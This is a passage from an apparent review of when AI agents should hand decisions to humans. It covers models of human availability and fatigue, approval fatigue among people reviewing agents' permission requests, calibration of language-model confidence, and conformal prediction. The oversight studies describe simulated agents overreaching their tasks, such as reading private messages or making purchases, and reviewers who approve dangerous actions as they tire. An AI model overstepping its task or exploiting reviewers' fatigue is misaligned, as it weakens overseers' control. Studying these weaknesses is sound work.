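The route planner in the last section allowed for drivers who take over late, but it assumed they then drive exactly as planned. Other models make different assumptions about the human, and a policy that suits one kind of human can be a poor choice for another.

The most optimistic assumption is that the human is always available and always right. *Oracular Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Armstrong-Crews and Veloso, 2007) describes an agent that learns nothing from its surroundings but can consult an "oracle" at any time, for a fixed penalty, to find out exactly which state it is in. *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) replaces the oracle with office workers who may be out or mistaken. *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator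 Models* (Costen, Rigter and colleagues) allows the human's performance to change during the task in a way the agent can't see directly.

| Model | Does the human respond? | Is the human right? | Can this change during the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong-Crews and Veloso | Always | Always | No |
| Rosenthal and colleagues | With a fixed probability for each person | With a fixed probability for each person | No |
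| Costen and colleagues | Always | Depends on a hidden condition, such as tiredness | Yes |

Treating the human as an oracle makes planning much easier because the agent never has to go anywhere to find help and one answer removes all its uncertainty. This let Armstrong-Crews and Veloso solve a problem with hundreds of thousands of state-action combinations. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which models when an AI system should escalate cases to people, still treats those people as perfect and leaves fatigue to future work.

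### Asking whoever is in the office

Rosenthal and colleagues model a robot that drives around an office building and sometimes loses track of its location. It can ask the person in the nearest office, who can tell it where it is but not which way to go. They call the model a HOP-POMDP, where HOP stands for "human observation provider".

Each person has an availability α, an accuracy η and a cost λ for answering a question. When the robot asks,

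P(correct reply) = α × η

P(wrong reply) = α × (1 − η)

P(no reply) = 1 − α.

A person with an availability of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.9 replies correctly 63% of the time, replies incorrectly 7% of the time, and does not reply 30% of the time.

This person resembles a noisy sensor, but asking them the same question again gives the robot no new information, whereas rereading a sensor can. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be in the east or the west corridor, and a sensor that is right 70% of the time indicates east. The robot's confidence in "east" rises to 70% after the first reading and, if the errors are independent, to 84% after a second reading of "east" and 93% after a third. Now suppose a person who is also right 70% of the time says "east". They will say it again when asked again, because their judgement hasn't changed, so the robot's confidence should stay at 70% however many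 times it asks.

Likewise, someone who was out a moment ago is probably still out, but an ordinary POMDP would treat each new request as an independent 70% chance of a reply, so the robot might keep asking outside an empty office. Rosenthal and colleagues therefore have the robot ask once and, if nobody answers, take the best action that doesn't involve asking.

Unanswered requests carry no penalty in this model, on the grounds that they didn't bother anyone. If an answer is worth V to the robot and carries a penalty of λ, the expected gain from asking is α × (V − λ), where α is the human's availability. When V is greater than λ, this gain is positive for any availability above zero, so low availability makes help less likely but never makes asking a mistake.

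A robot that has to stand and wait needs a stricter rule. Suppose an answer adds 3 units of utility, while answering and waiting in vain each subtract 1. The robot should then ask only people whose probability of being available is above one third. Some people hear a request and ignore it, but it still interrupts them.

The model is more useful for choosing a route. Rosenthal and colleagues measured how often people were available in 78 offices in their building, then planned a robot's trip to a laboratory past 37 of those offices. The best policy took a longer route because more people along it were likely to be in. They infer that the robot would complete more trips this way, but report no trips by a real robot.

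### Learning who answers

A robot new to a building has no data on who is usually in. Rosenthal and colleagues have it start with a guess, count how often people do and don't reply as it works, and recalculate its policy only when a statistical test shows that an estimate has changed significantly.

In a small simulated problem, two people were available to help a robot 70% and 40% of the time. The robot began by assuming that neither would ever answer, and after 5,000 runs it estimated their availability at 67% and 41%. It recalculated its policy 20 to 30 times, whereas earlier methods needed between a thousand and a million recalculations on a problem of similar size.

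The robot's estimates of availability can stay wrong however long it continues. It asks because it is unsure where it is, so when nobody replies, it can't tell who failed to answer and divides the silence among all the offices where it might be. Suppose it visits two offices equally often, and one occupant always answers while the other never does. If the robot attributes a quarter of each silence to the wrong office, it records 25 silences against the first occupant for every 100 replies. It will estimate that person's availability at 80% instead of 100%, and more visits will not change this because the proportions stay the same.

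Learning was also slow and reduced the robot's reward. The estimates took 1,000 to 2,000 runs to come close to the true values, or 100 to 200 days at ten trips a day. The learning robot earned an average reward of 3.0, compared with 5.6 for a robot that knew the true availabilities from the start and 4.7 for one that never experimented and always followed its current best policy. Rosenthal and colleagues still prefer their method because the robot that never experimented did very badly whenever it happened to try the less available person first.

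### An operator who may be tired

Costen and colleagues consider a drone that has to take a good photo at each of four places. For each attempt, a planner gives control to a human operator or an autopilot. An alert operator takes a good photo with probability 0.9, a tired operator with probability 0.3, and the autopilot with probability 0.6.

The planner can't see whether the human is tired. If b is its belief that the human is alert, the human's chance of success is

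0.9b + 0.3(1 − b) = 0.3 + 0.6b.

For a single photo, this is better than the autopilot's 0.6 only if b is above one half. With more photos to take, the threshold is a little lower, because letting the human try also gives the planner information it can use later.

The planner uses the photos as evidence of whether the human is alert. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.8 to the human being alert, and the human takes a bad photo. The alert case has weight 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the tired case 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so the probability that the human is alert falls to 0.08 / 0.22, or about 0.36, and the planner should switch to the autopilot. A good photo would have raised the probability to 0.92. The car in the last section needed an eye tracker to assess its driver, but this planner needs only the results of the human's work.

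The model assumes that the human tires at random while working, at an average rate given to the planner. Suppose an alert human has a 9% chance of tiring on each attempt, so that the chance of being tired reaches one half after seven attempts. If the planner initially assigns a probability of 1 to the human being alert, three bad photos in a row bring that probability below one half. In an earlier planner, Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2016) assumed that the human stays alert for a fixed number of attempts. If that number were seven, their planner would let the human continue even after six bad photos.

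In 2,000 simulated missions at each fatigue rate, the planner with a belief about the human used less petrol than either the fixed-number planner or one that picked the human's condition at random from the fatigue rate. The savings were modest, with average petrol use between about 520 and 545 units in every case, but much of this went on flying between the four places, which was necessary whichever operator the planner chose.

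The advantage was much larger when the planners had the wrong fatigue rate. Costen and colleagues configured both for humans who tire after seven attempts, then simulated humans who tired sooner or later. When the humans tired early, the fixed-number planner used far more petrol because it kept relying on them. The other planner detected the bad photos and stayed close to the best possible result.

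A similar result held in the game Angry Birds, where the "human" was software that played either well or badly. Updating the planner's belief about the player's skill helped most when the initial belief was uncertain. A planner that started with incorrect even odds did about as well as one given the true proportion of good players.

In the drone model, a tired human never recovers, and the planner gets no information about the human while the autopilot is in control. An alert human who has a run of bad luck may therefore lose control for the rest of the mission. Both tests used simulated humans.

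Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, tested a related idea on real people. A person steered a simulated robot across a frozen lake, where fog hid some of the slippery squares, and the robot could interrupt or override a move. The person and the robot both sometimes mistook safe squares for slippery ones or the reverse. The robot could not directly observe the person's willingness to go along with it, which could change during play, so it updated its belief after each move. In studies with 30 and 28 people, this approach improved the teams' scores and the players' trust in the robot.

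### When the human and the agents disagree

The drone's planner can stop using a human who performs badly, but it cannot question a particular decision. Transfer-of-control strategies have the same limitation, since the human's decision is final. Experiments with teams of simulated fire engines showed that this limitation matters.

In *The DEFACTO System for Human Omnipresence to Coordinate Agent Teams* (Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, 2005), three people helped teams of 4, 6 or 10 fire engines save buildings in a burning city. With four engines, strategies that involved the human saved more buildings than the agents did alone. With ten engines, the agents alone did better than every strategy involving the human for two of the three people. When the agents handed the human the tasks they couldn't do themselves, the teams helped by two of the people saved fewer buildings with six engines than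 with four. The fully autonomous team kept improving as it grew.

Each result is an average of only three runs, so the exact pattern may not hold for other people, but the experiment shows that human input can make a team perform worse. The human saw the whole city but could not follow each engine's situation, and had more to keep up with when there were more engines.

*RIAACT* (Resolving Inconsistencies in Adjustable Autonomy in Continuous Time), by Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, includes disagreement in the plan. After the human or the agent makes a decision, the other may object. The team can then carry out the decision anyway or spend time trying to resolve the disagreement. Resolving it leads to a better decision on average, but the team earns nothing if it misses the deadline.

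The timing has to be precise because fires spread within seconds. An ordinary MDP divides time into steps. Long steps may skip the moment when the team should switch, and short steps increase the number of states. RIAACT instead gives each action a probability distribution over its duration and computes the best action as a continuous function of the time left.

In one example, the human needs three seconds on average to decide. The agents should hand over the decision if more than 3.9 seconds remain, and take it back if the human is still undecided with 3.6 seconds left. If the human objects to the agents' decision and resolving the disagreement takes nine seconds on average, the team should try to resolve it only if at least 14.8 seconds remain. In this version, the team has to finish any action it starts. A 2009 version lets the team interrupt actions, so it can break off a discussion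 that is taking too long and carry out the decision it already has.

Schurr and colleagues tested RIAACT with six fire engines and a simulated human whose decision the agents disputed. About 8.7 seconds remained before the fires would spread out of control. RIAACT saved more buildings than always accepting or always rejecting the human's decision, but its advantage shrank as discussions became longer because they were less likely to finish in time. Discussions that average three seconds almost always finish within 8.7 seconds, those that average nine finish about half the time, and those that average twelve with little variation finish about 5% of the time. In that last case, RIAACT was only slightly better than the fixed rules.

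The researchers also set the chance that an objection was useful at one half, the value at which a fixed rule does worst. If the agents' objections were nearly always mistaken, always accepting the human's decision would do about as well.

### How carefully people check agents' requests

Today's language-model agents often ask for approval before they send a message, delete a file or run a command. Whether this helps depends on how often people refuse the requests they should refuse.

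In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a language model let some actions through and referred 10 to the user, including all 7 that went beyond the task. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

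| Group | Requests per person | Share of overreaching requests that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about everything | 18 | 40% |
| Asked when a model referred the action | 10 | 46% |
| Asked according to their own rules | 10.9 on average | 67% |

People who saw every action also approved 94% of the legitimate ones. A manager with the same record would be worth 2.4 in the invoice example, about half as much as a perfect one.

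People who saw ten requests spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with 8 seconds for those who saw all 18, but they stopped no more of the overreach. The group that wrote rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and then approved most of the requests that came up. Some of the most cautious people had chosen "never", so a larger share of the requests went to less cautious people, which raised the approval rate. This can't fully explain the result, because even counting the actions that the rules blocked automatically, the group stopped only 40% of the overreach. Writing the rules may have made people feel safer than they were, though Yan's experiment didn't test this.

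A study of eighteen requests in one sitting is too short to show whether reviewers become less careful over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents wrote for open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 28% in the earliest tenth of reviews to 42% in the latest tenth. The rise was smaller, from 30% to 37%, between the first and second halves of each reviewer's own record. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on the code, and those whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most.

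The reviewers may have learned that the agents' code was good. Yu and colleagues had no measure of its quality, and the companies behind the agents updated them during the seven-month study. The reviewers did not become more lenient in general, since approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. They could still have become either careless about the agents' code or justifiably confident in it. Yu and colleagues think the drop in comments favours carelessness, but a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent would also check less.

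The median time from submission to review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, perhaps because reviewers had a growing backlog. If so, an agent that sends more requests may lower the response rate as well as the accuracy of the replies.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had stopped checking permission requests because they were tired, short of time or overloaded with information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request contained too little information to judge. For example, a request to run a setup script doesn't show what the script will do. Anthropic and Perplexity have both described approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore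 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

Users who approve more actions automatically do not always supervise the agent less. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have stopped checking each step and started watching for problems.

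### When asking makes the answers worse

If reviewers check less carefully when they get more requests, their accuracy depends partly on the agent's policy. For example, *Queue & AI* (2026) describes a reviewer with a long queue who checks only the items that look riskiest, knowing that every minute spent on one item delays all the others.

In the invoice example, a handoff by an agent that was 90% sure was worth 14q − 9, where q was the manager's accuracy. Suppose the agent handles 100 such invoices a day, and the manager is right 95% of the time when asked hardly any questions. Each question per day lowers the manager's accuracy on all of that day's questions by 0.4 percentage points.

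| Questions per day | Manager's accuracy | Gain per question | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 87% | 3.2 | 64 |
| 38 | 80% | 2.2 | 83 |
| 60 | 71% | 0.9 | 56 |
| 76 | 65% | 0.04 | 3 |
| 100 | 55% | −1.3 | −130 |

The agent should ask about 38 invoices. One more question would gain about 2.2 on its own, but it would also make the manager slightly worse at answering the other 38. An agent that valued each question separately would keep asking until the gain per question reached zero, at about 76 questions, and would lose almost all the benefit of having a manager. If it asked about every invoice, the company would be better off without the manager.

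If the manager's fatigue builds up during the day and disappears overnight, the agent needs a different policy. Questions asked in the morning can make the manager's afternoon answers less accurate, so the agent should save the manager's attention for the invoices where it is worth most.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) accounts for changes in the human's accuracy with an MDP whose state includes the number of cases the human has already handled. Cases that the AI system handles don't add to this count. The human's accuracy first rises as they warm up, then falls along an S-shaped curve. In one example, it starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and then falls towards 50%, reaching about 73% when the human has done half of the session's cases. The model assumes the human starts each session fresh.

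The system learned which images to classify itself and which to pass to the human, within limits on the human's share of the work. With the same share of human work, it was more accurate than methods that assume constant human performance. The humans were simulated, so the test shows the benefit of planning for fatigue if real fatigue follows curves like the simulated ones.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) applies the idea to approval requests. A language model scores the risk of 125 coding-agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge, and sends those above a threshold to a reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action at first. After a certain number of reviews, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

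| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The best policy for these actions would be to send almost all of them if the reviewer never tired, but with a reviewer who tires, sending everything lets through more danger than sending about two thirds. Turan stresses that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, not from measurements of real people. Many dangerous actions get through even at the best setting, partly because the risk scores were poor on such difficult cases.

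A real agent would also need to know how careful its reviewer currently is. The drone's planner could infer this because each photo was visibly good or bad. An approval rarely comes with such feedback. The agent learns that the user said yes, but weeks may pass before anyone notices that the deleted file mattered.

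## What happens when the agent misjudges its own reliability?

The calculations so far have assumed that when an agent is 90% sure invoices are genuine, 90% of them are. This match between stated confidence and how often the agent is right is called calibration. A badly calibrated agent can do the calculations correctly and still ask a human at the wrong times.

### Measuring calibration

To measure an agent's calibration, someone has to record its confidence in each of many decisions, such as 1,000 invoice judgments, find out later which were right, and compare its confidence with how often it was right.

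| Stated confidence | Invoices | Share that were genuine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 800 | 98% | 1 point |
| 90% | 150 | 80% | 10 points |
| 70% | 50 | 60% | 10 points |

A reliability curve plots the third column against the first. A perfectly calibrated agent's points lie on the diagonal, and this agent's points lie below it, which means it is overconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of decisions in each group:

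0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.8 points.

The ECE depends on how the researcher groups the answers, so *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a model gets its best expected score by reporting its actual estimate of the probability that it is right.

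An agent can be well calibrated on average but overconfident in the few cases where a handoff matters. Suppose a second agent is 99% sure that each invoice is genuine. Of its 1,000 invoices, 900 come from regular suppliers and are all genuine, and 100 come from new suppliers, of which 90 are genuine. Overall, 99% are genuine, so the agent's expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But an invoice from a new supplier is only 90% likely to be genuine. Asking a manager who is right 90% of the time, at a cost of 1, would bring a net gain of 2.6 on each of these invoices, so the company loses 260 because the agent never asks.

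The first agent's errors in confidence may cost nothing, despite its higher ECE. With this manager, asking is best when the true probability is between 43% and 96%. The agent's 90% and the true 80% are both inside that range, as are its 70% and the true 60%, while its 99% and the true 98% are both above it. If the invoices within each group are alike, correcting the agent's confidence would not change any decision.

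The second agent lacks discrimination, the ability to assign higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. It is 1 for perfect discrimination and 0.5 for an agent that is equally confident about everything.

### What misjudgement costs

When the second agent gets an invoice from a new supplier, it calculates that paying is worth 9.4 and asking is worth 7.9. A warning from the manager would lower its confidence only to 92%, which is still above the 83% it needs to pay, so it concludes that the manager's answer would be worth nothing. In fact, paying is worth 4 and asking is worth 6.6, so the agent loses 2.6 by paying instead of asking.

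The opposite mistake does less harm here. An agent that estimates its reliability at 90% when it is actually 99% asks needlessly and gets 7.9 instead of 9.4. Of the 1.5 it loses, 1 comes from asking and the rest from obeying the manager's false alarms.

The next table shows how the average loss per decision changes with the amount at stake. The gain from paying a genuine invoice is still 10.

| Loss from paying a fraudulent invoice | Agent believes 99%, truth is 90% | Agent believes 90%, truth is 99% |
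|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 16.1 | 0.2 |
| 500 | 0 | 0 |

With 20 at stake, both agents correctly pay without asking. As the stakes rise to 200, overconfidence becomes much more expensive, while the cautious agent's questions become less wasteful. Once the possible loss exceeds about 220, even an agent that is 99% sure should ask, so the overconfident agent makes the right choice despite its error. An agent that is completely certain never asks, so with 500 at stake it would lose 43 on each invoice from a new supplier.

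### Where false confidence comes from

Unfamiliar situations are one source of misjudgment. An agent that has dealt mostly with regular suppliers may be just as confident with new ones. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, found a mild form of this when they asked three language models to predict their success at command-line tasks. The models lowered their predictions for a harder set of tasks, but the predictions fell 2 or 3 points less than the actual success rates.

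A model's confidence can also fail to fall when familiar questions become harder. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six leading models questions about financial documents, first with only the relevant files and then with a full folder. Accuracy fell by 4 to 18 points, and Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The test had only 41 questions, and some of its conclusions depend on how strictly answers are graded.

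An agent can also be overconfident because its model leaves out the possibility that matters. Suppose it considers only whether an invoice is genuine or forged, but the company has already paid it. The supplier's name, bank details and signature are all correct, so each check makes the agent more confident that it should pay. More evidence can't help, because the agent has no "already paid" hypothesis for the evidence to support.

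Language models add another difficulty because their confidence is often just a number they generate when prompted for one, and it may depend on the prompt's wording as well as on the evidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that the stated confidence of one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was nearly always either about 25% or above 80%. The value-of-information method of Dong and colleagues uses the model's own stated probabilities, so any such distortion directly affects the decision whether to ask.

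The last cause can affect an agent whose estimates are right on average. Suppose there are ten ways to settle an invoice without asking, each really worth 4, and asking is worth 6.6. The agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 7.1 on average, which is more than asking is worth. With only one option, the agent would wrongly act without asking 10% of the time. With ten, it would do so 64% of the time. This happens because the option that looks best is often the one the agent has overestimated most, an effect decision analysts call the optimizer's curse.

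Something similar may happen when a model generates many solutions and submits the one it rates highest. On one task in *Blind Spots*, the small model Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in only 1 of 32 attempts but scored 31 of them as successes. Its chosen solution passed 3% of the time, no better than a random pick. Across all the easier tasks, choosing by score raised success from 42% to 54%, but 85% of those tasks had at least one successful attempt.

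### How well language models judge themselves

Some models are well calibrated on short questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as arithmetic, spatial puzzles and the exact wording of books. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time. If it had stated 82.7% confidence on every question, its score would have been 0.143, so its confidence must have been higher, on average, when it was right. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time.

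Long tasks are harder to judge. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to several files. For each task, a separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work.

| Model | Before the work | A quarter of the way | Three quarters of the way | After the work | Actual success |
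|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 67% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 87% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 58% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

The fall in confidence shown in the middle columns was mostly about the same for attempts that would succeed and attempts that would fail, so it was a poor guide to which attempts needed a human. Estimates made after the work were also slightly worse at telling successes from failures than those made before it, although the differences were too small to be sure of with 100 tasks. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking solution distracts the model from the difficulty of the task. In one case, a copy gave a 45% chance of success because the task required a setting it could not look up. Another copy gave 82% after seeing a finished solution, but that solution failed.

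Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked agents how confident they were after each step of 499 programming tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through a task, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence grew quickly on tasks they would solve and more slowly on tasks they would fail, so it was most informative early on. If an agent like this waits until late in a task to decide whether it needs help, it must rely on a less informative confidence estimate.

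Barkan and colleagues also tested how overconfidence affects decisions. They offered models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure, chosen so that the model could complete half of them. The models' choices were close to rational given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth offer, which raised its profit. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. The researchers had to switch off the models' hidden reasoning for this test, so the models might do better in normal use.

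On the same terms, GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate of a 73% chance of success would make attempting a SWE-bench Pro task look worth 46 cents. At its actual success rate of 35%, an attempt would lose 30 cents on average.

Smaller models tend to be more overconfident. On the easier tasks in *Blind Spots*, the large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 points on average, compared with 22 and 38 points for two small ones. On one of the harder tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

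As agents improve, there is less room for them to overestimate their average success rate. Suvarna and colleagues report that the best systems solve 87.4% of the harder command-line tasks, so those systems can overestimate their average success on these tasks by at most about 13 percentage points. But in the invoice example, an overestimate of 9 points was enough to stop the agent from asking when it should have.

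### Recalibration and second opinions

The simplest remedy is to record the agent's decisions and replace its stated confidence with how often it has been right at that level of confidence. If 90% of the decisions it was 99% sure about were right, the planner should use 90%. A common version, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve to the record. Kaddour and colleagues found that it cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of the estimates GPT-5.2-Codex made after doing the work from 42 points to 1.

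Platt scaling doesn't improve discrimination, because it keeps the cases in the same order. GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC was only 0.58, so after recalibration its confidence would be close to 35% for nearly every task. Recalibration helps if the agent had been acting alone when it should always have asked, but it can't pick out the tasks where a human is most needed. It would do nothing for the agent that is 99% sure of every invoice, because that agent's confidence already matches its average accuracy. The company would need a separate record for new suppliers.

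Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small language model to state how likely it was to succeed at its task. In a text-based simulation of household chores, its expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate) fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12. Much of this improvement came from the model learning that success was rare. Only 6% of the steps belonged to successful attempts, and the model's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

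Discrimination improved too, though less. Among the 10% of early steps where the model was most confident, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The model got better at recognizing which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Over all steps, it was still overconfident when its confidence was highest, which is when an agent decides it doesn't need to ask. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) estimates the chance of success from the whole record of an agent's work, rather than only its final answer.

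Another remedy is an ensemble, which combines several models or several runs of one model and treats disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. It works badly when the members make the same mistakes. In 87% of tasks, the three models tested by Kaddour and colleagues agreed beforehand on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. The average of GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates from before and after the work was 37 points too high. Taking the higher of the two raised the error to 44 points, as the optimizer's curse would suggest, and taking the lower reduced it to 29.

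Telling the model to look for bugs before estimating its success lowered overconfidence by 13 to 15 points but cost about twice as much. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell about equally for good and bad solutions, so recalibration would have corrected the overconfidence better. For the other two models, they fell more for bad solutions, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

### Conformal prediction

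Conformal prediction uses past cases to work out how many options the agent must keep open to include the right one often enough, without trying to correct the agent's confidence. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it in KnowNo, a system for robots that follow spoken or written instructions.

The procedure has six steps.

1. Collect example situations like those the robot will face, and label the right action in each.
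2. For each example, have a language model list four possible actions, add "an option not listed here", and assign a probability to each of the five.
3. Give the example a score of 1 minus the probability of the right action. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
4. Choose the acceptable failure rate, ε. With N examples, sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q̂.
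5. In a new situation, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂.
6. If one option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask a human to choose.

Suppose there are nine examples, and the model gave the right action probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.1. Each example's score is one minus that probability. For a failure rate of 20%, the cutoff is the eighth-lowest score, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. That score is 0.7, so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.3. If it is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave, it might give the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.35, in which case it keeps both and asks. If the probabilities were 0.8 and 0.1, it would use the plastic bowl without asking.

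This works because the new situation comes from the same source as the nine examples, so its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten. There is an 80% chance that it falls in one of the first eight places, in which case the robot keeps the right option.

The method guarantees that the right option will be among those kept at least 80% of the time, averaged over all the sets of examples the designer might have collected. An unlucky set could do worse, so Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a slightly stricter threshold, which gives a 99% chance that the set they collected meets the target. If the human always chooses correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen action, the task success rate will also meet the target.

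The system can meet its target success rate even when the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, but it asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the last two options regardless of content, the system still met its 85% target for choosing the right plan. However, it asked for help in 86% of trials, compared with 67% with PaLM 2.

For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each example by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct action at any step. Using the resulting threshold at every step gives a guarantee for the whole task. A robot arm sorting toy food had a 74% success rate, close to its 75% target, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials.

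### What the guarantee leaves out

The success rate is an average over all situations, including those where the robot asks for help. Suppose the target is 85% success and the robot acts without asking in a third of situations. If all its failures fell in that third, 45% of the actions it took without asking would be wrong, and the guarantee would still hold. The guarantee also does not cover each type of situation separately, so an agent could meet its overall target while failing often with new suppliers.

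The procedure also doesn't account for the stakes. It counts putting a metal bowl in the microwave and putting a block on the wrong side of a plate as one failure each, and it has no term for the burden of answering a question. It can hold failures to a chosen rate, but someone still has to decide what failure rate justifies the interruptions.

The guarantee no longer holds if new situations differ from the examples. *ENCP* (2026) tested simulated agents that follow written directions through buildings. In buildings the agents had not seen, ordinary conformal prediction kept the right move 85.4% of the time, short of its 90% target. A modified method reached 96.5%, but the average number of moves it kept rose from 2.6 to 6.7. With that method, designers could choose how often the agent consulted a simulated helper, which never made mistakes. The agent reached its destination 71% of the time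 without help, 91% when it asked at 32% of steps, and 99% when it asked at 69%.

Changing a model's settings can break the guarantee, even when the model and the kind of questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small language models on multiple-choice questions, with a target of keeping the right answer 90% of the time. The tests varied the temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options, and the numerical precision, which companies often reduce to save memory. When the settings matched those used for the calibration examples, the models kept the right answer 90.2% of the time. With other settings, the average was 63.9% and the worst result was 50.8%.

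The failures were concentrated at low temperatures, where a model puts more probability on its top-ranked option and the others are more likely to fall below the threshold. A robot using such a model would ask less often and make more mistakes, and its owner would get no warning. Doula and Mühlhäuser also tested a safer procedure, which computes a threshold for each group of settings and uses the most cautious one. This restores the guarantee for all the settings tested, but the robot keeps more options and so asks more often.

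Other researchers have tried to improve the method. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to the examples that most resemble the new question, which brought the results closer to the target when the subject changed. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the robot's language model to leave fewer options open, which reduces requests for help.

The human can also be wrong. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (2026) criticizes KnowNo for assuming that people always answer correctly. If a robot with a target success rate of 85% asks for help in 67% of trials and the human chooses wrongly in 10% of those, its success rate could fall to about 78%. A stricter target might not make up the difference, because the robot would ask more often and so receive more wrong answers.

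## Can the agent learn when to hand over?

The calculations so far require numbers such as the manager's accuracy or the chance that a driver takes over in time. Designers rarely know these numbers before the agent starts work. They can't test a car on every road or know who will sit in it. Early tests can also make an agent look more capable than it is.

The agent can collect some of this information as it works. It can estimate how often people help, as Rosenthal and colleagues' robot did when it recorded which offices replied. It can also learn when people let it act alone, or learn the handoff rule directly from past decisions.

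### Learning from approvals and overrides

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner that learns from a person's reactions how much autonomy to use. At each step, the planner chooses an action and one of four levels of autonomy.

| Level | Who acts | What the person can signal |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | The person | Nothing |
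| Verified | The agent, after asking permission | Approval or disapproval |
| Supervised | The agent, while the person watches | An override, or no objection |
| Unsupervised | The agent alone | Nothing |

The system keeps a list of the levels of autonomy it may use for each action in each situation. Designers might start by ruling out unsupervised driving near pedestrians. The system also estimates how likely each human feedback signal is and updates that estimate whenever the person responds.

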